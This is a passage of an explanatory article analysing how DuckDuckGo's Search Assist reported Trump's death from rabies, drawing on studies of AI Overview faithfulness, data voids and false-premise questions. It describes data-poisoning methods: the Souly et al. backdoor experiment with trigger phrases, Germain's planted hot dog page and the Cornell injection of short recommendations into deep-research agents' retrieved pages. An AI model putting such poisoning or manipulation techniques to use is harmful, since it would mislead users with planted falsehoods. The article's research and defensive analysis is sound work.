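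The researchers then downloaded the pages that each Overview cited. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split the Overviews into single factual claims and compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. A short paragraph about the 2026 NFL Draft, for example, yielded 13 claims. After they set aside 92 Overviews with no claims or no readable sources, they had 98,020 claims, each with one of five labels:

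| Label | Meaning | Example of a claim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states it directly | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 pm (a page gave this time for 2025) | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages conflict | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 (one page gave 2023) | 1.4% |
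| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (the pages described a flyby) | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival (the pages named other sellers) | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues counted the ambiguous, incorrect and omitted claims as unsupported. Together these made up 11.0 percent of all claims. In 41.9 percent of the Overviews, no claims were unsupported, while in 64 Overviews all of them were. Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts by hand and agreed with 98, including all 60 that fell under the three unsupported labels.

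The true figure may be lower, for two reasons given in the paper. The researchers did not download pages from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, so a claim that came from one of them could look unsupported. If those sites supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Google also takes temperatures and forecasts from live data, and the figures on a cited weather page had often changed by the time the researchers saved it. Only 48 percent of claims in the climate category passed the test, although many of the others were probably correct when Google displayed them.

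NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* also reports the one-in-nine figure, but says a small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabricated and the rest lacked citations. In the paper, every Overview had citations. The cited pages didn't mention the point in 63 percent of the unsupported claims, a cited page contradicted it in 24 percent, and the pages disagreed with each other in the rest. Google told NPR that Overviews sometimes draw on several pages and run extra searches in the background. The researchers had already compared each claim with every cited page they could download, so the use of several pages explains little. The background searches could explain some of the claims the cited pages didn't mention, if Google used pages from those searches without citing them, but readers couldn't check those claims either.

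The study measures faithfulness to sources, not truth, so one in nine is not the error rate of AI Overviews. Some unsupported claims are true, and a false claim counts as supported if a cited page backs it. If the rabies answer had been in the sample, most of its claims would probably have passed as clear or vague, because WKNA49's article backed them. The ABC News link would not have changed that, since the method requires only one page to support a claim.

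### A wide or a narrow meaning

The best argument for defining "hallucination" broadly is that someone who reads in a search engine's answer that the president is dead ends up with the same false belief whether the model invented the death or copied it from a source. Most users will never open the cited page to find out which. A broad definition also stops a company from excusing a false answer by blaming a false source, since the company chose to display the answer.

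The process inside the model is also much the same in both cases. The Meta AI denial was consistent with the model's training and the rabies answer was consistent with the article, but neither output depended on whether it was true.

The argument for a narrow meaning is that the two faults need different fixes, and fixing one can leave the other unchanged or make it worse. A company can reduce invention by telling the model to keep to the supplied text, letting it decline to answer, and checking each sentence against the cited pages, much as Xu and colleagues did. None of this would have stopped the rabies answer. Telling a model to keep strictly to its source makes it more likely to repeat a hoax when the source is one. To prevent that, the company has to select pages better or compare them with other pages before the answer appears.

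Xu and colleagues scored the credibility of the sites that AI Overviews cited, using ratings by experts and the public, and found that source quality and faithfulness were largely independent. Choosing more reputable sites would therefore do little to stop a model from adding unsupported claims.

The wide meaning can also make an error seem more inevitable than it was. Futurism complained in 2024 that "hallucinate" had become a "responsibility-dodging synonym for bullshitting", and noted that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said hallucination might be an "inherent feature" of large language models. He may be right about invented claims, but search companies were choosing between reliable and unreliable pages long before they had language models, and nothing inherent in a language model made DuckDuckGo's software pick WKNA49.

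The wide meaning of "hallucination" does little harm when describing what happened to users, but the narrow one is better for deciding what to fix. Tom's Guide ends with the hope that DuckDuckGo's "hallucination problems get ironed out". Even with a model that never added a word its sources did not support, Search Assist would still have reported, from the same WKNA49 article, that Trump had died of rabies.

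## Whether it was data poisoning

Tom's Guide also blamed data poisoning. The term seems to fit, since Search Assist repeated a false article from WKNA49, but people use it for two different attacks with different remedies.

### Training poisoning and retrieval poisoning

In training poisoning, someone plants text in a model's training data so that the model learns something false or harmful. Developers train language models on enormous collections of text, much of it copied from the public web. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine which word it predicts next. A planted document shifts those numbers slightly, and the shift remains after training ends.

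In retrieval poisoning, someone plants a false web page or post so that a system fetches and repeats it when answering a question. The system gives the model the false text along with the user's question. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so answers to questions that bring up other pages are unaffected.

| | Training poisoning | Retrieval poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually months, until a developer trains and releases a new model | Hours or days, once search software finds the page |
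| Persistence | As long as the model is in use, though further training may weaken the effect | As long as the software keeps fetching the page |
| People affected | Potentially anyone who uses the model, in any product | People whose questions bring up the page |
| Repair | The developer retrains or replaces the model | The search company blocks the page, or the site removes it |

A post that a search system fetches today may also end up in the training data for next year's models.

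### The evidence in the rabies case

The best evidence against poisoned training data is the timing. Search Assist gave June 7 as the date of Trump's death, and Futurism had its screenshot by June 25. For a model to have learned the story in training, its developer would have had to collect the text, then train, test and release the model, and DuckDuckGo would have had to start using it, all within eighteen days. The joke about Vance may be older, so a model trained in the spring of 2026 could conceivably have learned that part. But WKNA49's article also included Vance, so Search Assist could have taken that detail from the article.

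Search Assist also cited the article, which was live on the web, and DuckDuckGo tells users that the answers come from the cited pages. The irrelevant ABC News link shows that a link alone is not conclusive, but the details of the answer match WKNA49's article.

The correction recorded in the AI Incident Database is also evidence against poisoning in training. As Dellinger notes, DuckDuckGo uses other companies' models. If one of them had been poisoned in training, DuckDuckGo would normally have had to switch to another model or wait for the supplier to retrain it, but it can block a web page itself. This evidence is weaker than the timing, because DuckDuckGo could also have hidden a poisoned model's answer without repairing the model. It is not publicly known what the fix was.

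A direct test would have been to ask the same model the question with its web access turned off, but none of the coverage describes one. If a widely used model had learned the story, though, other products built on it would probably have reported Trump's death too, and no such case appears in the coverage. Brave's AI feature repeated only the story about Vance.

The OECD's entry attributes the error to "poisoned training or input data". The timing all but rules out poisoned training data, but "input data" is accurate because it can include a page fetched for a single question. According to the entry's summary, the Reddit campaign "seeded fake stories online" and the AI cited fabricated news, which describes retrieval poisoning.

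Gray writes that DuckDuckGo's model "absorbed and regurgitated" the Reddit post. "Absorbed" suggests training, and Fordyce, the Monash researcher she interviewed, says AI companies are running out of natural text to train on and will put up with some poisoning to get Reddit's grammar, vocabulary and jargon. He may be right about future models, but poisoned training data can't explain an answer that appeared within eighteen days of the date it gave. If Gray used "absorbed" loosely, to mean that the model processed the post when it answered, her only error is leaving out WKNA49.

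The false text almost certainly came through retrieval. That doesn't mean someone poisoned the retrieval, because a search system can fetch a joke that nobody planted for it. Google's AI Overviews once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce based on a Reddit joke written eleven years earlier, long before AI Overviews existed.

The rabies story falls somewhere between that accident and an attack. Members of r/poisonai wrote it for AI systems to repeat, but it is unclear whether WKNA49's operator also meant to fool search engines or just copied a popular joke. "Retrieval poisoning" is a fair name in either case, since an AI system did repeat the story, as the members wanted. DuckDuckGo's statement that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked" fits better if the operator meant to fool search engines.

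### How few documents can poison a model

Data poisoning did not cause the rabies answer, but it is a real danger. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training text, and one earlier experiment used 0.1 percent. Developers train larger models on more text, so under that assumption the largest models would be the hardest to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute in London and the AI company Anthropic. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

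The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each collection. Each contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. They wanted to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition. The model was supposed to write normally until the trigger appeared in a prompt, and then produce gibberish.

To test the attack, they gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the responses, which measures how unpredictable a text is. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed.

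The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. At the older figure of 0.1 percent, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues got similar results with other behaviours. They continued training an existing model, Pythia, so that a trigger made it switch from English to German, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. The same was true in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made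 little difference to the attack on Llama.

However, when the researchers kept training the German-switching model on clean text alone, the backdoor's effect slowly weakened. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the safety training that companies do before releasing a model, and earlier research on this is inconclusive.

The figure of 250 may not apply to r/poisonai, whose 45,000 members could write that many posts in an afternoon, because the experiment trained models to react to a trigger phrase, not to repeat a false statement about a famous person. A rare phrase has little other text to compete with, but false posts about Trump and Vance would compete with the great deal of text in any large training collection that describes them as living politicians. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviours would take more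 documents. Their results make it plausible that a determined group could affect a future model in some way, but they don't show that 250 posts about rabies would make one say that the vice president is dead.

### The hot dog test

The closest precedent for the rabies answer is a false page about hot dogs that Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, published in February 2026. Lily Ray, a specialist in search engine optimisation, had told him that changing what AI tools told people could be as easy as publishing a blog post. He describes what he did in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the transcript of a Scientific American podcast interview.

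Germain wrote an article for his personal website, which gets little traffic, ranking technology journalists by how well they eat hot dogs. He put himself first and based the ranking on a South Dakota championship that never took place. The others on the list were invented reporters and real ones who had given him permission. Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews, its Gemini app and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, according to Germain's BBC article, as quoted by Schneier.

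Germain chose a silly subject partly because he thought it might be unethical to have chatbots call him the best technology reporter. The subject also made the test easier. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed practically no searches for it, so one page could dominate the results. The test shows that a single page can determine an AI answer when hardly anyone else has written on the subject. It is much weaker evidence about subjects with plenty of good sources, and Germain expects AI to do well on questions like what Plato's main ideas were.

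He also published a page about fictional traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When the interviewer, Kendra Pierre-Louis, searched for the subject during the recording, Google's AI Overview described Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who supposedly used hoops to direct traffic.

Another journalist, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, published an article that ranked her above Germain, but the AI tool she was trying to influence still named him champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because his BBC article and several blog posts had by then repeated his claim, although the BBC article did so only to explain that it was false. If he is right, exposing a hoax can strengthen it, because software that counts mentions may not distinguish repeating a claim from debunking it.

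Like the imaginary championship, Trump's supposed death from rabies was the subject of very few pages, even though he is one of the most written-about people in the world. A search for exactly that subject would have favoured those pages.

Schneier, a well-known security expert, titled his post about the test "Poisoning AI Training Data". But a page that appears in answers within a day almost certainly got there through retrieval rather than training, so he confused the two kinds of poisoning, as some reporters on the rabies story did.

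### The Cornell study

Germain's test was a stunt that covered one subject and didn't count failures. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech measured how often planted text gets through. They studied deep-research agents, programs that break a question into many web searches and write a long report with citations.

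The researchers found that the many searches often led back to the same few pages, so they may protect less against a single bad page than one might expect. They put 176 questions on 11 subjects, such as antivirus software, dating apps and cancelling a subscription, to three openly available agents called STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17 and 23 percent of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content, and more than half of those were on Reddit. In one group of product comparisons, OmniThink fetched the same YouTube page for 11 different questions.

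The researchers then simulated an attack without posting anything online. Their software intercepted the agent's search results and added about 13 words to the short extract from one page, recommending an invented product or business. One example praised Sol Azteca, a nonexistent Mexican restaurant near Austin, Texas. The agent's report then listed Sol Azteca among real restaurants as "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit page whose extract the software had altered.

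| Result with one altered page | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search returned the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| The report named the invented product or business, out of all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| The report named it, out of runs in which the search returned the page | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract gives the success rate as 38 to 51 percent of the generated reports. That range, from the last row of the table, excludes every run in which the altered page never came up. Over all runs, the rate was 22 to 37 percent, which is still high for 13 words on one page.

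The attack also worked when the agents received whole Reddit threads. The researchers added about 130 words to up to three threads per subject, and the added words made up no more than 4 percent of the retrieved text. When a search returned one of those threads, the report named the invented product or business in 30 to 53 percent of cases.

The outcome varied widely by subject. STORM recommended an invented roadside assistance service whenever the altered page came up, but never an invented cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a fake breakdown service blends into a discussion of such services, while the model responds more cautiously to an unknown cryptocurrency. For weight-loss supplements, the altered pages never came up, perhaps because health authorities and similar sites dominated the search results.

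Zhang and colleagues did not attack any commercial product, because they would have had to plant false text on the live web. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, which brought the study to wider attention in June 2026, nevertheless describes the study's targets as the agents behind tools like ChatGPT and Google's AI search. For OpenAI's and Google's research agents, the researchers could only count citations. User-written sites received 12.1 percent of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4 percent (three of 748) of those from OpenAI's Deep Research, so the danger may vary a good deal between products.

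All three agents used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that was about two years old at the time of the study. A newer model might be harder to fool. The researchers also chose subjects where people often rely on forum advice, and they did not test how quickly moderators would remove a planted comment.

Unlike these agents, Search Assist writes a short answer from one or two sources, so a planted page competes with fewer sources once the software has selected it. In the Cornell experiments, the planted text was a plausible recommendation inside an otherwise genuine page, while WKNA49's article was entirely false. The study supports the general point that a model often repeats whatever retrieval gives it, but its percentages can't be used to estimate how likely the rabies answer was.

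Hal Triedman, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that many such systems treat similarity to the user's question as a stand-in for accuracy, which would help explain why Search Assist relied on WKNA49's article.

### Marketing aimed at AI answers

Most people who try to influence AI answers are selling something. Marketers call this AI-engine optimisation (AEO), after search engine optimisation, the practice of getting pages to rank highly in search results.

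The moderators of r/biohackers banned new posts about peptides and hormone treatments after sellers of both flooded the Reddit group. "Companies are using us for AEO", they wrote in a post that 404 Media quotes, adding that the quality of discussion had suffered. To deal with a problem that AI search had created, the group also stopped members with an honest interest in peptides from starting discussions about them.

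A moderator later gave 404 Media an example of what they had been dealing with. Someone had posted screenshots from a dose-tracking app and asked for advice about cholesterol. Once the thread had comments, the poster added a link to the app, saying that people kept asking about it. The moderator, who believes that the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments, eventually deleted the thread.

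After an early version of the Cornell paper appeared, moderators of medical supplement groups said that sellers were already attacking the groups this way. Zhang and colleagues then tested Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from such groups. The altered text came up for 21.5 percent of the questions, and in 10 percent the agent recommended a compound that does not exist. Bad advice about an unapproved drug could do more harm than a false report of a president's death, which most people can easily check.

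Companies also do this on their own websites. Germain mentions a study in which ChatGPT answered questions about the best product of a given kind. In around 44 percent of cases, it cited a ranking that a company had published with itself in first place. The main difference between such a page and his hot dog ranking is that the page is about a real product.

These cases support Fordyce's view that poisoning and AEO work alike. He also told Gray that a small amount of published material on a subject can change how an AI presents it. The difference between advertising and deception lies in the content and in how open the author is. A hotel is advertising if it accurately lists its facilities on its own site in words that a search system can easily match to a question, but it is deceiving people if it writes its own praise under the names of imaginary guests.

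### Defences and their limits

On May 15, 2026, Google changed its documentation to make clear that its spam policies for websites also cover AI-written answers, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). The definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) connects the change with Germain's BBC investigation, though Google says it only clarified rules it was already enforcing.

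Google looks for violations with automated systems and sometimes human reviewers, and it can lower a site in the results or remove it. The policy concerns manipulation rather than truth. Germain's hot dog page would break it because he wrote the page to influence AI answers. WKNA49 is harder to judge. If its owner used AI to mass-produce low-value pages to rank in searches, the site would violate the ban on what Google calls "scaled content abuse". If it was a satirist's joke for human readers, it might break no rule, even though its article would be just as misleading in an AI answer.

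The policy applies only to Google's search engine, and DuckDuckGo takes most of its ordinary links from Bing. A penalty also comes only after a violation is detected, and Germain's page reached the answers in less than a day.

Websites can remove planted text before a search system finds it. Reddit told 404 Media that it has long experience with fake accounts and will ask suspicious automated ones to verify that they are human. But Tingwei Zhang, the Cornell paper's first author, pointed out that a planted restaurant tip looks just like a real one, and a moderator can't reasonably forbid people to recommend restaurants. On r/poisonai, the false posts are obvious, but the moderators want them there.

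The search company can also filter what it retrieves. Zhang and colleagues tried several ways of doing so.

The simplest defense was to block sites with user-written content. The researchers ran Co-STORM with eight such sites blocked, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, which removes any text planted there. The average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. According to the abstract, blocking degrades the reports, but the measured score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale. The researchers argue that their scores are poor at detecting the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible, but it means the harm from blocking is still largely unmeasured. Blocking Reddit would not have kept out the WKNA49 article, which was on its own website.

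The Cornell researchers also tested whether software could recognise planted text by its style. Some older attacks on retrieval systems used garbled strings of words, which have high perplexity, so a filter could discard them. The Cornell texts were fluent, and 300 altered extracts had lower perplexity on average than 300 genuine ones. A filter that discards high-perplexity text would therefore have removed real users' clumsy comments and kept the planted recommendations. WKNA49's article, which cited "sources familiar with the situation", would probably have passed such a filter easily.

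A second language model could check each retrieved text before the first model uses it. Zhang and colleagues calculated that checking every page would increase model calls by 33 to 61 percent, or by 7 to 11 percent if the system checked only user-written pages. They give no success rate for this method. The cost matters for a free search engine that produces millions of AI answers a day, though DuckDuckGo could limit the check to sensitive claims, such as the death of a public figure.

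Finally, they looked for signs of manipulation in the finished reports. They compared each poisoned report with the one the same agent wrote for the same question without the planted text. The attack had changed only a sentence or two, so the two reports were more alike than clean reports on different questions about the same subject usually are. Software that looks for unusual reports would therefore miss the poisoned ones.

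The rabies answer should have been much easier to detect this way. Without WKNA49's article, an accurate answer would have been the opposite, that Trump was alive. But a search company doesn't have a clean copy of each answer to compare with the one it is about to display, so it would have to check the claim against other sources.

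## Why the system did not doubt the story

Tom's Guide blamed the rabies answer partly on "weak source verification", which it considers common in AI systems. DuckDuckGo has not published what checks, if any, Search Assist applies to a page before the model summarises it. Any such checks failed to stop a story that most adults would have rejected at once.

Someone told in late June that the president had died on June 7 would object that everybody would have heard by now. They would only need to notice that the death was missing from the news, even if they knew nothing about WKNA49. DuckDuckGo's description of Search Assist mentions no step in which the software checks for such missing coverage.

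### A question that took the death for granted

The search in the published screenshot, "when did trump die of rabies", is a false-premise question, one that assumes something untrue. Its wording affects which pages the search finds. An accurate article about Trump from mid-June would have no reason to mention rabies, and the ABC News report did not mention Trump, so WKNA49's article fitted the query better than either. Software that compares meanings instead of words has the same problem, because an article about Trump's death is closer in meaning to a question about his death than an article about his schedule is.

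The wording of the question also affects what the model writes. People seldom ask when something happened unless it did, so in ordinary writing a date usually follows a "when" question. Developers also train assistants to give users the information they request, which probably strengthens the tendency. In this case, a retrieved page seems to have supplied a date as well. Replying that Trump was alive would have contradicted both the question's premise and the only passage that addressed the question.

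### How well models reject false premises

Researchers have tested models on such questions for several years. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026), a study of why models answer unanswerable questions, uses FalseQA, an older public collection of 1,374 questions, half of them answerable and half with false premises. Even people who write tests can find it hard to decide whether a premise is false. One question, "How to light and put out the fire at the same time?", appeared under both labels, and the researchers had to reword one copy.

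*MultiHoax* (2025) reports that early language models struggled with simple false premises but recent ones handle them easily. It therefore uses questions in which the falsehood emerges only when the reader connects several facts. *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested models that process images as well as text, using three main types of false premise and thirteen subtypes. The models still struggled, though extra training on the task improved them significantly.

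The rabies question should have been easy by these standards, but some models still fail on simple premises. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tests a small language model that runs on the user's own device. The test had 110 questions with false premises, some of which asked about a property of something that doesn't exist. The model invented answers to 69.1 percent of the questions. The rate was 43 percentage points lower for a comparable model called Gemma, 56 points lower for Llama and 62 points lower for Ministral.

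Search Assist may well run on a small model too, since most of the company's models on Dellinger's list are small. If so, the choice of model could have greatly affected how Search Assist handled the question.

Another recent study, *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), tests how models react when users get facts wrong. It turned multiple-choice questions into statements by filling in right and wrong answers, such as "Beijing is the capital of Japan". The study put 2,685 false statements and 895 true ones, in five languages, into prompts that asked the model either to verify the statement or to provide information. The prompts also varied in how much authority they claimed. The study found, as stated in its title, that models respond to factual errors "ambiguously and ineffectively".

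A model can use its training alone to reject the statement about Beijing, but not a report of a death that supposedly happened after its training ended. The system needed more pages from the web to check the premise of the rabies question.

### Whether a neutral question got the same answer

No other report confirms Gray's statement that the false answer appeared when users asked whether the president was dead. She may have known of a second case or described the screenshot loosely.

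If she is right, the error was much worse. "Is Trump dead" does not presuppose his death, and plenty of people ask it without having heard of the rabies joke. Reliable pages on the subject also already existed. In late August 2025, Trump made no public appearances for several days, and a rumour spread that he had died. AFP's *Trump dismisses 'fake news' after death, illness rumours go viral* (2025) cites a NewsGuard count of about 104,000 mentions of the hashtag "Trump dead" on X, with 35.3 million views. Trump denied the rumours at a White House press conference on September 2.

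Fact-checkers responded at once. *How Donald Trump's untimely and untrue 'death' unfolded on social media* (Tuquero and Ramirez Uribe, 2025) pointed out that Trump had spoken live that day and that photographers had seen him leaving to play golf. It traced part of the rumour to an incomplete quotation from Vance.

A search for "is trump dead" in June 2026 could therefore have found well-known outlets saying that he was not. To answer yes, Search Assist would have had to choose WKNA49 over all of them. This is possible, because the denials were nine months old and search engines often favour recent pages for questions about the news. But the error would then come almost entirely from the choice of sources, not from the wording of the question. The screenshot supports only the milder case, in which the wording helps explain the error.

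### The data void

A data void is a search topic with few or no reliable pages, so unreliable ones fill the results. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd developed the idea for ordinary search engines. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) credit their 2019 work and apply the idea to chatbots that search the web.

The void concerned Trump and rabies together, not Trump himself. Journalists had no death to report, and fact-checkers address false claims that many people have seen. Until late June, the story had circulated mostly among people who knew it was a joke. A newspaper that denied it would have puzzled its readers and given the joke a much larger audience. As a result, the only people who wrote about the subject were those repeating the story.

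Google's AI Overviews had made a similar mistake in February 2025. *New sources of inaccuracy?* describes an answer that cited as fact an April Fool's article about microscopic bees powering computers. The claim was so absurd that presumably no engineer had published a denial.

The coverage that began on June 25 filled the void. Mimikama, for instance, published an article headlined "Did Trump die of rabies?", which is close to what a user might type. Anyone who repeated the original search in July would have found several pages calling the story false, even if DuckDuckGo had changed nothing. The disappearance of the false answer is therefore weak evidence of how well the company's repair worked.

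To measure how much such gaps matter, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 prompts based on Russian disinformation to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok on April 22, 2025. They ran each prompt four times per chatbot in each of two cities, Manchester and Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5 percent, supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers cited the Pravda network, a group of websites linked to the Kremlin, and most of these warned that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation source.

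The wording of the prompts made a large difference. All 34 citations came in response to ten specific prompts. Five of these came from an earlier NewsGuard report, and five closely followed details that only Pravda's sites had published, such as stories about biological laboratories in Armenia. The other three prompts, which led to none, covered broad claims that reputable outlets had already debunked.

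The researchers conclude that a chatbot will usually repeat disinformation only if a user asks a very specific question, reliable sources barely cover the subject and the chatbot's safeguards fail. The rabies search met all three conditions. The researchers' sample was small and the chatbots they tested are now well out of date, so the 5 percent figure is weak evidence about chatbots in 2026. The difference between specific and broad prompts is more likely to have lasted, because it depends on what the web contains as well as on the models.

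Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, reached a similar conclusion in a working paper. According to NPR, he found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Dozens of Reddit posts and a news-style article supported the rabies story, and there were no denials. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checks may greatly improve models' answers once they enter the training data. This does not help with a rumour that is less than three weeks old.

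Alyukov and colleagues present data voids as an alternative to deliberate manipulation, and argue that fears of manipulation are exaggerated. But the two explanations are compatible, as they partly concede by noting that people can create voids artificially. A hoaxer who invents an unusual combination of words will have written most of the pages that contain it. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, gives the example of false stories that the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury properties with stolen aid. The stories named particular places, such as the Vuni Palace hotel and casino in Cyprus, and repeating the names helped the stories exploit data voids. The members of r/poisonai similarly paired Trump with rabies, whether or not they were thinking of data voids.

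### What the silence of other outlets was worth

Some rough arithmetic shows how strong the objection that "everybody would have heard" is. The figures here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

The method is Bayes' rule. It starts with the odds that a claim is true before considering the evidence, and multiplies them by a factor for each piece of evidence. The factor is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence supports the claim if its factor is above 1 and counts against it if the factor is below 1.

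Trump turned 80 in June 2026. About 6 percent of American men that age die within a year, so the starting probability that one dies in a given 18-day period, about a twentieth of a year, is about 0.003. This is higher than the starting probability of the reported death, because it covers a death on any of those days, whereas Search Assist gave the date as June 7.

The WKNA49 article gets a factor of 10. If Trump had died, nearly every news site would have reported it, so the probability of such an article would have been close to 1. A factor of 10 therefore means a one-in-ten chance that an unknown site would publish the story if he were alive. This is also generous, because Search Assist searched the web for pages that matched the story rather than checking a site chosen at random. A Reddit group was spreading the story, so such a page was likely to exist whether or not he was alive. If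 so, the factor should be close to 1.

The fact that no major outlet reported the death gets a factor of 1/10,000, which may be too high. If Trump was alive, almost certainly none of them would report that he had died. If he had died on June 7, all of them would have had to miss or suppress the news until June 25, even though reporters follow a president every day and his death would immediately put someone else in office.

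| Step | The president | An obscure man of the same age |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| After one unknown site reports the death | 0.003 × 10 = 0.03 | 0.003 × 10 = 0.03 |
| After allowing for the silence of major outlets | 0.03 × 1/10,000 = 0.000003 | 0.03 × 0.99 = about 0.03 |

For the president, the odds that the story was true are about 3 in a million. Even if the silence were a hundred times weaker as evidence, they would be only 3 in 10,000. The article alone would not have been enough to justify believing the story, since it raised the odds to only about 3 percent.

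When a report says an obscure man has died, a lack of coverage by major outlets is almost no evidence against it. They would ignore his death 99 times in 100, so the factor is 0.99. An unknown site would also deserve more trust in his case, because hardly anyone fakes the death of someone so little known. The same reasoning applies to the hot dog championship that Thomas Germain invented and discussed with Scientific American. The national press could easily miss a real contest of that kind in South Dakota, so the lack of coverage would not have shown that his was fake.

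A lack of other coverage also becomes stronger evidence against a report as time passes. An hour after a president's death, other outlets might still be confirming the news, so a single early report could be correct. After eighteen days, such delays no longer explain the lack of coverage.

Search Assist could not easily tell that other news outlets had not reported the death. A search returns pages that exist, and no page records that every newspaper has failed to report something. The model received passages about the death and none about the lack of other reports. But the software could have run a second, broader search for recent news about Trump. Any report of something he did after June 7 would have directly contradicted WKNA49's story.

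### Weighting sources by reliability

The most obvious remedy is to give pages from reliable publishers more weight. In the arithmetic above, each publisher would get its own factor, perhaps 10 for an unknown site and several thousand for a major news agency that reports a president's death.

Small publishers would bear much of the harm. *MEDIAREF* (2026) examines how well language models can update media background checks, which are short assessments of a news source's credibility. It found that some outlets are too little known to have independent ratings or fact-checks, though they may be trustworthy on local matters. A model then has no evidence for or against them. One model wrote that The Jackson Sun, a Tennessee newspaper, had no public record of failed fact-checks.

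The same sentence would probably have been true of WKNA49 before June 25. A system that treats unrated outlets as unreliable will rank real local newspapers too low, but one that accepts them by default will let in imitations. Adjusting the standard to the claim would be fairer. One local site is a good source for a road closure in Charleston, and may be the only one, but it is not enough for the death of a president. Requiring more evidence for a claim like that would do little harm to a real West Virginia station.

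The language model could also assess the sources itself, as some chatbots already do at times. NPR mentions a ChatGPT answer with a warning that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media.

*The SMeL Test* (2025) measures this ability with invented subjects, so that models can't rely on what they learned in training. One task is to ignore a dubious source, and it uses 600 made-up entities, including government agencies with invented budgets and staff numbers. Another is to resolve contradictions between documents that give slightly different figures. Search Assist needed the first skill, because the model apparently had no reliable page to set against the hoax and would have had to disregard the only evidence it had.

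### Requiring a second source

A system could require a second source to confirm a serious claim before stating it. Counting links would not have stopped the rabies answer, which already cited two pages. The software would have to check that both pages support the claim, and the ABC News report did not support it.

The sources also have to be independent. Jezebel joked that WKNA49's article, "sourced from poisonai's work", had given the AI its "corroboration". If the article came from the Reddit posts, it adds no evidence to them. Software can detect copied sentences fairly easily, but WKNA49 had reworded the joke. Requiring confirmation from an outlet that does its own reporting is safer, though this again favours large publishers.

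Coverage would drop most on obscure subjects. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) presents encyclopedias that language models wrote from their own training, and checks 20,092 claims on 2,010 subjects against Wikipedia and selected websites. As the subjects moved further from the starting point, the share of claims the checkers confirmed fell from 94 to 56 percent, while the share they found false stayed below 2 percent. They could neither confirm nor refute the rest, which made up more than two fifths of the claims at the far end.

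The paper argues that the models did not make more false claims about obscure subjects, and that there was too little outside evidence to check the claims they made. That is too confident, because some of the unverifiable claims may be false. But many are probably true, and strictly requiring confirmation would remove them along with the errors.

Such a rule also delays true news, because the system has to wait for a second outlet to report the death. The delay would probably be minutes for a president, but for a local official it could be days, or a second report might never come.

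The extra searching also takes time and money. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots usually give better answers when he asks them to look at the evidence again and summarise it. He thinks this is almost always worth doing. A company that did it automatically would need at least one more call to the model for each answer.

### Challenging the premise

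Before answering when Trump died, a system could check whether he died. The simplest way is to also search for a neutral version of the question. Searching "is trump dead" would have brought in pages that the original wording excluded, including the fact-checks from 2025.

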